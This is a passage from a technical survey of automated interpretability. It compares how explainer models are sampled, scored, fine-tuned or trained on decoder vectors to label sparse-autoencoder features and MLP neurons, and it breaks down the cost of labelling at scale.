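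The loss should be greatest in wide SAEs, where features tend to be more specific. Puri and colleagues found that clarity was 0.57 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.46 for one with 65,000. Paulo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, with median detection rising from 0.70 for an SAE with 16,000 features to 0.74 for one with 131,000. The subject models differed, but both findings make sense if narrow features are easy to tell apart from random text and hard to describe exactly. Many SAE features in the tests by Puri and colleagues fit this description. The labels were close enough to the concept to do well on natural passages, but not precise enough for anyone to write text that activated the feature.

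Features that respond to one distinctive word, or to a broad topic, should lose little with a smaller explainer. As noted earlier, a small model is also enough for labels based on a list of promoted tokens. But none of these comparisons separates results by feature type, so this is an inference from examples and differences between scores.

Larger explainers make the same kind of mistake, though less often. One Llama feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". That label fits "Hates" but is much too broad, and the example text written from it did not activate the feature at all.

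## Fine-tuning an explainer on selected labels

The explainers compared so far mostly wrote one label per feature. Choi and colleagues had a small model write dozens of labels for each neuron, kept the one that scored highest, and then trained the model to write labels like the ones they kept. They used this method to label all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### The procedure

Each of these neurons needs two labels, because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The activation is a product of two terms,

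$$\phi_i = \text{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z),$$

where $z$ is the vector entering the MLP block, $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ are learned weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The second term can have either sign, so the product can too. One neuron in the paper is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. With one label per sign, the whole model needs 917,504.

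The pipeline has seven steps:

1. **Collect passages.** The software runs the subject model over about a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text, cut into passages of at most 95 tokens. It splits them into training, validation and test sets, and finds the strongest passages in each set for each sign of each neuron.
2. **Sample.** For 2,000 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini writes 50 candidate labels per sign. Each prompt has its own draw of 10 to 20 strong training passages and one randomly chosen worked example, so that the candidates differ.
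3. **Score.** A scorer simulates the neuron from each candidate on 25 validation passages, of which 20 are the strongest and five are random.
4. **Select.** The software keeps the highest-scoring candidate.
5. **Fine-tune.** GPT-4o-mini trains on the winners for one epoch. The input is a set of strong passages with no worked example, and the target output is the winning label.
6. **Label everything.** The tuned model writes 25 candidates per sign for every neuron, and the scorer picks the best. These are the labels that Transluce released.
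7. **Distil.** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trains on the released labels of 8,000 random neurons.

Steps 2 to 4 keep 4,000 labels out of 200,000. Step 5 trains the model to produce in one attempt what previously took 50 attempts. The training data includes only the selected labels, so the model has to learn what makes a label good without rejected ones for comparison. *SAEExplainer* later trained on pairs of selected and rejected labels instead.

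### A scorer fast enough for millions of labels

Step 6 produces about 23 million candidates, and testing each on 25 passages takes about 570 million simulations. The prompted method of Bills and colleagues was too slow for this. In that method, a general-purpose model reads the label and then the passage, with a placeholder after each token where the activation should go. The predicted activation is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability $p_t(j)$ that the model gives each number $j$ at token $t$:

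$$\hat a_t = \sum_{j=0}^{10} j\,p_t(j).$$

The model can fill all the placeholders in a single pass, but it has to be large to do the task from a prompt alone. The placeholders and separators also make that prompt long, and most proprietary models won't work because they don't provide the probabilities.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a scorer whose only task is to predict each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its input is just the label and the plain passage, with no system prompt or worked examples. It predicts the current token's activation at each position, where a language model would normally predict the next token. For a label about deadlines and the passage "Submissions are due September 1st", it returns eight numbers, one per token.

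Ideally, the scorer would be trained on accurate labels, but identifying them requires a scorer, so the researchers trained in two stages. In the first, they took 2,000 random neurons, plus 109 whose labels mention special tokens, and paired each of about 105,000 passages with a randomly chosen candidate label, regardless of quality. They used the resulting scorer to rank the candidate labels for 2,000 other neurons, then trained a second scorer on the top-ranked labels, with five passages per label.

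The second stage probably helps because a scorer trained on random candidates learns that labels are often wrong. When a label has little to do with the true activations, the safest prediction is close to the average. Training on better labels should teach the scorer to rely on the label. However, the second scorer may also inherit the first one's biases, since its training data was selected using the first scorer.

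### Best-of-k for one neuron

The neuron described earlier that responds to "ab" inside English, Russian and Italian words shows how much candidates can differ. These are five labels that the explainer wrote for it, in paraphrase:

| Candidate label | Score |
|---|---|
| Delimited terms, especially technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
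| Word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or questions of quality | 0.08 |

The first label partly describes the prompt, because the software put delimiters around the words. The second describes part of the pattern. Only the third would help someone predict where the neuron is active.

Suppose the pipeline had sampled only $k$ of these $n = 5$ labels. With the scores sorted from lowest, $s_1$, to highest, $s_n$, the expected best score is

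$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_i,$$

because the fraction is the chance that label $i$ is the best of those drawn. This gives 0.25 for one label, 0.45 for two, 0.61 for three, 0.74 for four and 0.86 for all five. The gain shrinks with each extra label, from 0.19 to 0.12.

Selection only works if the candidates differ, which may be why Choi and colleagues got lower scores with reasoning steps in the prompt.

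### The power law

Averaged over 2,000 neurons, the best score from the untuned GPT-4o-mini rose with $k$ along a power law that levels off at a ceiling $S_\infty$:

$$S(k) = S_\infty - a\,k^{-b}.$$

A curve fitted to the scores for values of $k$ up to 25 correctly predicted the scores from 26 to 50. Each doubling of $k$ multiplies the remaining gap to the ceiling by $2^{-b}$. If $b$ were 0.5 (a hypothetical value), 25 samples would close 80% of the gap between a single label and the ceiling, and another 25 would close a further 6%.

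A simple model of sampling produces a curve of this shape. Suppose that no label for a neuron can score above some maximum, and that a candidate has a chance of about $c\,\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ of scoring within $\varepsilon$ of it. The chance that all $k$ candidates fall further short than that is

$$(1 - c\,\varepsilon^{\alpha})^k \approx e^{-c k \varepsilon^{\alpha}}.$$

This probability is small once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $(ck)^{-1/\alpha}$, so the typical shortfall shrinks in proportion to $k^{-1/\alpha}$, which is a power law with $b = 1/\alpha$.

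Fine-tuning raised the whole curve. The untuned GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 samples to match the score the tuned model reached with 50. If a label of a given quality is rare, with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of getting at least one in $k$ attempts is about $kp$. The tuned model needed a third as many attempts, so it was about three times as likely per attempt to write a label that good. The fitted ceiling also rose, which suggests the tuned model can write some labels the untuned one would hardly ever produce.

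Fine-tuning reduces the total number of labels sampled only in a large project, because its training data took 200,000 candidate labels. The tuned model's advantage should be smaller with fewer samples, because the ceilings differ. If 25 samples from the tuned model are as good as 50 to 75 from the untuned one, fine-tuning saves 25 to 50 candidates per sign, or 50 to 100 per neuron. It would then take 2,000 to 4,000 neurons to offset the 200,000 candidates, not counting the compute for fine-tuning itself. For a few hundred features, it would be simpler to sample more labels from the untuned model.

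### The 8B explainer

The distilled Llama model scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini that generated its training labels. This is only weak evidence that the 8-billion-parameter Llama is the better explainer, because it also had better training. It was trained on four times as many neurons, and each example was the best of 25 labels from a tuned model rather than the best of 50 from an untuned one. It also shares a tokenizer with the subject model and the scorer, which may help with neurons that respond to parts of words. Still, the result shows that a model small enough to run on one's own hardware can label neurons as well as a tuned proprietary one. Transluce released the GPT-4o-mini labels only because that model was faster to run at scale.

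Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and rose again in later layers. The pattern was the same for the untuned GPT-4o-mini, the tuned GPT-4o-mini and the distilled Llama, so it probably comes from the neurons or the scorer, not the explainer. In some layers, including 14 to 18, the scores form two peaks, so the average describes a typical neuron poorly.

### Comparison with a human expert

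In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own pipeline. Four experts first labelled a few neurons, and the one whose labels consistently scored highest, a member of the research team, went on to label 100. This person saw the same passages as the explainer, could check draft labels with the fine-tuned scorer, and wrote about three per neuron. The work took six hours. The tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 labels for each neuron. On both sides, the label with the highest validation score went on to the test passages:

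| Scorer | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated label won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The human could use the scorer throughout, which gave them an unusually good chance of a high score. But the model had 25 attempts and the human had three, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than an expert at reading the passages. In EleutherAI's test bed, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote only one label per feature, the human labels scored 0.06 higher on simulation. The units and scorers were different there, but the number of attempts could explain much of the reversal. Comparing the human labels with the average of the model's 25 candidates would show how much.

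### Does the scorer favour familiar labels?

The fine-tuned scorer was trained on labels written by GPT-4o-mini and then scored labels written by a fine-tuned version of the same model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may have learned links between wording and activations that a person wouldn't recognise. Suppose GPT-4o-mini tends to write "specific terms" for neurons that are active on punctuation. The scorer could learn to predict punctuation from that phrase, and the label would score well even though it would mislead a reader. Fine-tuning the explainer on the highest-scoring labels would then make such labels more common.

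The prompted 70B scorer had no such training, and the automated labels also scored higher with it. Their lead was 0.04 instead of 0.06, but a less accurate scorer tends to shrink all correlations in roughly the same proportion. The relative lead was 11% with the fine-tuned scorer and 12% with the prompted one, so there is no sign that the training biased the fine-tuned scorer towards automated labels. This evidence is weak, though, because the reported p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 0.017, so the true lead under the prompted scorer could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.07.

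The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues checks whether sentences written to fit a label activate the neuron, without using simulation. Over 2,560 neurons, Transluce's labels passed 89.8% of the time, against 85.6% for single labels that the untuned GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same source of passages. This is nearly 30% fewer failures, a gap too large to be chance, so the method improves labels on a measure other than its own score. But the test hardly penalises broad labels, and the result combines the effects of sampling, selection and fine-tuning.

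None of these tests asked people to use the labels. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting people's predictions of activations from a label and training the scorer to match them, which would address the problem more directly.

### Does selection reward luck?

When scores are noisy, the label with the highest score was probably a little lucky. When Choi and colleagues took the best of 25 labels for each of 100 neurons and scored those labels again on the test passages, the scores fell by 0.04 on average.

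This is a small part of the gain from selection. If the candidates' scores for a neuron have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the best of 25 should score about 0.3 above their average. Losing 0.04 of that leaves 87% of the gain. The comparison with human labels isn't affected, because it used the test passages.

Most of the other scores in the paper, including those behind the power law, come from the same validation passages used to select the labels. Rescoring only the winning label for every neuron would have taken another 116 hours of GPU time. Luck raises the winning score more when there are more candidates, so it accounts for a small part of the power law's rise. Fine-tuning may also help slightly more than the comparison of 50 samples with 150 suggests, since the untuned model's score would include more luck.

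### Only the strongest activations

The most serious limitation is the choice of passages. The explainer received only a neuron's strongest passages, and 20 of the 25 used for scoring were also the strongest in their set. The other five, chosen at random, lower the scores of very broad labels but will seldom include a close negative.

Puri and colleagues tested the released labels for 1,000 neurons in layer 19 and found that many with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score did only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Labels from their own prompted pipeline, which had no fine-tuned explainer, had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

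A label can score well in simulation while missing much of what activates a neuron. For one neuron, Transluce's label describes names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" and has a simulation score of 0.77. Such names do activate the neuron, but so do the word "is" in certain contexts and some patterns in code, and the label's purity is close to zero. The label by Puri and colleagues is also incomplete, since it mentions only "is", and it has lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity. Transluce's label can still score highly in simulation if names dominate the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

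Puri and colleagues blame fine-tuning on labels chosen for their simulation scores. That is plausible, since training on winners spreads whatever the score rewards. But the pipelines differed in other ways too:

- Puri and colleagues drew their explainer's passages at random from the 1,000 strongest, specifically to avoid outliers.
- They used single sentences from the Pile, while Transluce used chats and web text with a chat header in front.
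- They chose test passages by the size of the activation regardless of its sign. If they also ignored the sign when computing purity, a label for positive activations would lose points wherever the neuron was strongly negative.

Comparing tuned and untuned explainers on the same passages would show whether fine-tuning is the cause. If the passages are the cause, the remedy is to put weaker ones in both the prompt and the validation set. Choi and colleagues describe this change as easy but left it to future work.

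The behaviour being explained sometimes depended on activations well below a neuron's strongest, which the labels might not describe. Some neurons associated with the Bible were also active on text with no biblical content. Steering the model required labels that distinguished the contexts where a neuron matters from related ones where it doesn't.

### Later explainers that read examples

Transluce published the weights of the 8B explainer and the scorer in October 2024. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both models to label groups of neurons that together contribute to an answer. It marked the tokens that had most influenced each group, instead of those on which the group was most active. The data still consisted of passages with a number for each token, so neither model needed retraining.

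Arora and colleagues compared the explainer with a human expert on eight groups that help Llama answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The best of 20 automated labels averaged 0.774 and the expert's labels 0.779. The expert did better on the three groups whose role is to make the model say something, such as "Austin" (0.69 to 0.57), while the explainer did better on the other five (0.90 to 0.83). Eight groups are too few to be sure, but an explainer trained on what activates neurons could be expected to do worse when a group's role is to produce a particular word. To describe the groups' effects on the output, the researchers used a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, because the data on those effects includes possible next tokens that don't appear in the passage.

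*NeuronScope* (Liu and colleagues), which also used a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scorer, criticises best-of-k because the explainer gets no feedback between attempts. However, Liu and colleagues didn't compare their own revisions with the same number of independent labels.

Few other groups seem to have trained explainers to read example passages. *feature-interpreter-Q_8-GGUF*, a small explainer from the Hugging Face user lyraaaa, reads a feature's top tokens, example contexts and similar features, and returns a label with a confidence level. It was trained on 4,597 labelled features from an SAE that has only 5,120, so its value depends on how well it works on other SAEs. The reported training loss of about 1.68 does not measure how well it does so.

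Transluce has kept its scoring method but changed the explainer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learn to describe their own internal features by reading each feature's vector instead of passages. A new fine-tuned scorer, which Transluce released in December 2025, still checks a label by predicting activations token by token.

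## Explainers trained to read the feature's vector

The explainers described so far work from text, which can be passages that activate a feature, tokens that it promotes, or both. A newer kind receives only the feature's decoder direction. This vector is added to the explainer's own activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and the explainer must describe the vector in words.

An active feature corresponds to some multiple of its decoder direction in the residual stream, so if the feature has any effect, the subject model's later layers must already respond to that direction. A copy of the subject model has the same layers, so it should only need training to describe what they extract from the vector.

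### Injecting the vector

In *SAEExplainer*, the prompt is the same for every feature. It asks for a clear, accurate explanation of the feature represented by a placeholder token. After the explainer's second layer, the software takes the activation vector $h$ at the placeholder and changes it to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|},$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The scaling makes the added vector $\alpha$ times as long as the activation vector already there. The later layers process the result, and the explainer writes the label one token at a time. The method uses $\alpha = 1$ and comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, who trained models to answer general questions about activations.

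*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) injects the vector at the last four tokens of the prompt with $\alpha = 0.2$. When the explainer was trained with other values, results barely changed between 0.1 and 1, but at 0.01 the share of labels that agreed with a reference fell from 52% to 19%. If $d_i$ is at right angles to $h$, its cosine with $h'$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is 0.71 for $\alpha = 1$, 0.20 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.01 for $\alpha = 0.01$. The last value is about the typical cosine between two random directions, so it is surprising that the weakest injection worked at all. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes stronger injection for models that answer general questions, but for feature labels the strength seems to matter little above 0.1.

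Injection strength matters much more when the explainer has not been trained. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, injected the direction of a feature for event listeners in code into a Llama model that had not been trained to read such vectors. At three strengths, the model described a small hill, a device that detects events, and a formal meeting. All three descriptions were fluent, so a reader could not have told from the wording that they were wrong. After training, the descriptions at all three strengths were about event handlers or callback functions, and 98% to 100% of texts written from them activated the feature.

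The basic method is supervised training. Researchers inject a feature's direction into the explainer and train it to assign higher probability to each token in an existing label for that feature. They then test it on features that were not in the training data.

### Does a model explain its own features best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested whether a model trained this way describes its own features better than another model does. The researchers trained several explainers on SAE features from all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using labels from Neuronpedia, then tested them on 1,550 other features. GPT-4.1-mini judged how similar each new label was to Neuronpedia's, and a fine-tuned scorer computed simulation scores. The last column gives simulation scores for whole activation vectors, which none of the explainers had trained on. All scores are out of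 100.

| Explainer | Similarity to Neuronpedia | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
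| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five strengths | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

For feature labels, the table supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that models have "privileged access" to their own internals. The explainer seems to need activation vectors that resemble the subject model's, or a good conversion between the two, but it doesn't have to be the same model. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model whose activation vectors are very similar, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. The 70B model has longer activation vectors, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts the 8B model's vectors to its own format. It did badly when the matrix started from random values, but almost caught up on features when the researchers first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations on the same text.

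A smaller test on Gemma 2 9B supports this reading. Gemma 2 9B scored 43.5 for similarity on its own features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, perhaps because it is better at following the request for a description. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5.

In the main comparison, the 70B model's feature labels were no better than the 8B model's, even though the 70B model is far more capable. Its greater language ability would probably have helped if it had been given passages instead of the feature's vector.

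The table also shows that the explainers do more than look up a similar feature. Copying the label of the nearest training feature scored 58.5 for similarity, well below 76.2. The paper's claim that a model needs little data to explain itself has weaker support. With 1,024 labels per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final similarity score and 80% of its final simulation score. But the untrained model already reached 81% of that final simulation score when the researchers took the best of five strengths. With 1,024 labels per layer, Qwen3 8B reached only 24% of its final simulation score, so a model with unrelated activations clearly needs more data.

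### Training on filtered labels

Before training their explainers, Meng and colleagues manually checked Neuronpedia's labels for 200 random features of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 features, the passages that activated them most strongly showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones. Only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label, and given the sample size, the true share could be from about 8% to 17%.

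They responded by using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to filter the pairs. The model read each feature's passages and label, and the software kept the pair only if the passages shared a pattern and the label was specific and fitted at least 87.5% of them. This left 12,000 to 48,000 training pairs from each SAE of about 262,000 features, plus separate pairs for testing. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters to explain their own features, injecting each direction at the layer it came from and training only the layers after it.

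The same Qwen model then judged whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. These are the percentages that agreed for 1,000 filtered test features, after training on 12,000 labels:

| Explainer | About a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Two thirds | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6 | 18.7 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 24.5 |

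For the 27B model's best layer, agreement rose from 36.4% with 1,500 labels to 51.0% with 24,000 and 52.3% with 48,000, an average of about three points per doubling. The 1.3-point gain from the last doubling is within the range of chance, although agreement on a stricter test set rose by 5.5 points with the same doubling.

The fall at later layers probably comes from where the software injects the vector. At the 1B model's last tested layer, only three layers remain to turn the vector into words. *SAEExplainer* injects every direction after the second layer, whichever layer the SAE was trained on, and does better on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B than on layer 20. Early injection gives the first layers a vector from much later in the model, but this seems to do little harm. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested removing the layer number from the prompt or giving a wrong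 one, and about three quarters of the tokens in the labels stayed the same, so directions seem to keep much of their meaning from layer to layer.

An agreement of 52% is hard to interpret because the judge accepts labels that overlap strongly, labels where one covers only part of the other, and labels with a strong direct association. By this standard "mathematics" agrees with "algebra", and the web development label from earlier might agree with the better one about Dart, so the score barely penalizes overly broad labels. The judge doesn't accept every label, since the untrained 27B model agreed with only 1.6% of the references, but shuffling the trained explainer's labels between features would have been a better control.

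A disagreement can also come from a poor reference label. In the Llama experiments, the researchers examined 100 labels that the judge had given the lowest score. They attributed about 43% of these scores to a vague or wrong Neuronpedia label and 11% to the judge. One of the features is active on phrases like "rather than". Neuronpedia had described it as technical terms about computation, while the trained explainer described it as phrases that express comparisons or contrasts. Filtering should make such cases rarer in the Gemma tests, but it also limits the results to features with a clear pattern and a good existing label, which least need a new one.

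### Transfer to other SAEs and models

A trained explainer can label the features of a new SAE without retraining if the SAE comes from the same layer of the same model. Meng and colleagues applied the 27B explainer to an SAE with about 65,000 features that it had not trained on, and agreement was 64%, higher than on the original SAE. The new SAE may have been easier to label because it was narrower, and narrower SAEs tend to have more general features.

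For features of another model, they trained a conversion from the smaller model's activations to the 27B model's. It needs no labels, only the activations $x$ and $y$ of the two models on the same tokens, and it has the form $y \approx Wx + b$. To convert a feature's direction $d$, they looked at how much adding it changes the output:

$$\big(W(x+d)+b\big) - \big(Wx+b\big) = Wd.$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so the software injects $Wd$.

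With this conversion, the 27B explainer agreed with 18.2% of the reference labels for the 1B model's features, compared with 17.6% for the 1B model's own explainer. For the 4B model's features, the 27B explainer agreed with 32.8%, compared with 37.6% for the 4B model's own explainer. Using a much larger explainer barely changed the score for the 1B model's features, so the low scores for small models may have as much to do with their features and reference labels as with their ability to explain them. The conversion must also lose some information, and the results don't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the features and labels.

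When two directions are injected at once, the explainer can combine them in one label. A feature for love and enthusiasm plus one for coffee produced "love of coffee", and one for river names plus one for overflowing produced "river overflow". The researchers selected these examples, but the results suggest that the explainer reads the vector's content instead of retrieving a memorised label.

### Can an explainer beat its own training labels?

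Pepper and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which transforms the vector before injection. Its simplest form is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where $\alpha$ is one number and $b$ is a vector, 4,097 trained numbers in all for Llama 3.1 8B. The vector $b$ is the same for every feature, yet it accounts for about 85% of the improvement in validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts labels outside the training data. That figure says more about wording than about meaning. When the researchers injected $b$ without a feature, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels, and learning a style makes many tokens of a label easier to predict.

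On a 70B Llama model, texts written from the best adapter's labels activated the feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the labels it had trained on. But the adapter wrote six candidates at different injection strengths and the researchers kept the best, while the 50% came from six copies of one label. When they instead picked the best from the original label and five paraphrases, the figure rose to 60%, so about half of the gain came from picking among different candidates. The rest seems to be a real improvement, as the adapter's labels also did better on a detection test, with an F1 score of 0.75 against 0.70 for the paraphrases. On features from *Llama Scope*, a different collection of SAEs, the best detection result only matched that of the original labels.

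An explainer can be more accurate than the noisy labels it was trained on, just as a fitted line can be more accurate than the points it was fitted to. Suppose that 60% of the labels for a group of similar features are right and that the wrong ones are all different. An explainer that learns the most likely label for features in that group will be right much more than 60% of the time. This works only if the errors are scattered. If most of the labels are too broad in the same way, the explainer will learn to write broad labels.

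Karvonen and colleagues did not find such a gain. They trained a model on about 45,000 labels written with GPT-5 mini, keeping only labels that scored above 80% on detection. The model became much better at describing features but did not surpass GPT-5 mini. Their filter had already removed many of the errors that training could have averaged out, which may explain the difference.

### Rewarding labels that activate the feature

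*SAEExplainer* goes beyond imitation by using the subject model's activations as a training signal. It starts with supervised training on 10,000 to 40,000 of Neuronpedia's default labels, without filtering them. Then, for each of another 5,000 to 10,000 features:

1. The explainer writes six candidate labels.
2. A language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate.
3. The subject model processes the texts, and each candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
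4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label $y_w$. The rejected label $y_l$ is normally the best of those that scored at least 15% lower.

The software skips features for which no candidate produces a strong activation or all the scores are close. It then trains the explainer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

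Here $\pi$ is the probability the explainer gives a label, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this round of training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the explainer from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred label becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Since the rejected label is usually only slightly wrong, the explainer has to learn a fairly fine distinction. In a second round, the improved explainer writes new candidate labels, usually for the same features, and the process repeats.

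The table gives generative accuracy in percent on 300 other features per layer. The last column gives the lead, in percentage points, over the better of the two sets of labels discussed earlier, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from passages.

| Subject model and layer | Activation Oracle | SAEExplainer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 20.3 | 46.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.0 | 54.5 | 5.1 |
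| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 31.2 | 58.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 21.8 | 52.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The Activation Oracle is a weak baseline here because the standard training for these models includes questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification and predicting nearby text, but no feature labels. Even so, its labels came within a point of Neuronpedia's defaults on Gemma 2 9B.

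The lead over GPT-5 and Claude is less certain because the reward and the test are so similar. Their prompts differ, and the test counts how many texts succeed while the reward takes the strongest, but training on the reward should still give the explainer an advantage on the test. The test with human annotators is more independent because it used natural passages. Annotators picked the activating passage for 43.7 of 50 features with the trained explainer's labels and 40.7 with Claude's, a difference too small to be conclusive with 50 features. With Neuronpedia's default labels they picked it for 31, so the trained explainer's lead over those labels is secure.

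The trained explainer also scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude on the test of what a feature does to the output, averaging 67% across the six layers compared with about 62% for each of them. No part of its reward measured this effect, so the gain probably comes from reading the decoder direction instead of passages.

### What each stage of the training adds

On layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of preference training raised generative accuracy by 26%, the input score by 20 points and the output score by five points. The second round improved all three by smaller amounts. One feature's label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly enough. After the first round, the label mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts activated the feature strongly enough. After the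 second, it specified ships of the Royal Navy, including cancelled ones, and all of the texts did so.

The same example shows the risk of a reward that doesn't penalise narrow labels. If the feature also responds to other navies' ships, the score overstates the quality of the final label. When the researchers increased the number of candidates from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They suggest that choosing the strongest activation from a larger pool favours narrower labels. A detection test on passages from the whole activation range would show how much the labels miss, but the paper doesn't include one.

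With 15,000 features in total, using 10,000 for supervised training and reusing the other 5,000 in both preference rounds worked better than giving each of the three stages 5,000 new ones. A good supervised start matters because preference training can only choose among labels the explainer already writes.

### What the vector leaves out

An explainer that reads a feature's vector doesn't need passages collected for each new feature, so it can label features that are rarely or never active in the corpus. But rare features differ from those it was trained on, because the training labels come from features with enough passages to describe. In the error analysis of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 18% of the worst-scoring labels belonged to features active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

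The encoder determines when a feature is active, so the decoder direction also leaves out that information. In the earlier example of a mathematics feature that stays inactive on algebra, the direction may simply represent mathematics without revealing the exception. Conversely, the features of the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained scored well on labels written from passages, but an explainer that reads decoder directions might well have struggled with them. No study here gives an explainer both the vector and the passages, although each contains information that the other lacks.

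Some researchers have tried to remove the dependence on labels. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a training method in which one model describes an activation vector in words and another reconstructs the vector from those words. After a supervised start, training rewards accurate reconstruction. But a text can identify a vector without describing it truthfully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment where such texts were enough to identify the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were still better at determining what the vectors represented.

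A vector reader will also write a confident label for a feature that has no pattern. Filtering makes this more likely, because an explainer trained only on coherent features has seen no examples where the correct answer is that there is nothing to describe. Catching such labels requires testing them on passages, which brings back some of the work that reading the vector avoided. Testing a random sample of features would give an estimate of the labels' average quality, but it wouldn't identify the bad labels among the untested features.

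## What it costs to label millions of features

A labelling run has three costs: writing the labels, testing them, and running the subject model over a corpus to find passages. For $N$ features, the total is

$$C = N k\,(T_{in}\,p_{in} + T_{out}\,p_{out}) + N m\,s + C_{corpus}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of labels the explainer writes per feature, $T_{in}$ and $T_{out}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens per label, and $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the prices per token. The pipeline tests $m$ labels per feature at a cost of $s$ each, and $C_{corpus}$ is the cost of the pass over the corpus. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, but a label is about 30 tokens long and the prompt can exceed 2,000, so the prompt usually makes up most of the cost of writing a label.

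### Transluce's bill

Choi and colleagues published the most detailed cost breakdown. Their explainer model generated 25 candidate labels for each activation sign (positive and negative) of 458,752 neurons, which took 22.9 million calls. These calls used 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, or about 2,200 and 26 per call. The calls cost $15,951 and the 2,891 GPU-hours of scoring cost $5,174, for a total of $0.046 per neuron.

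These token counts give the same amount, to the cent, at the rates OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists for a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini ($0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens). Input tokens account for 96% of the cost. Generating only one label per sign would have cost about $640, with no scoring needed because there would have been no candidates to compare. Best-of-25 therefore made the run 33 times as expensive.

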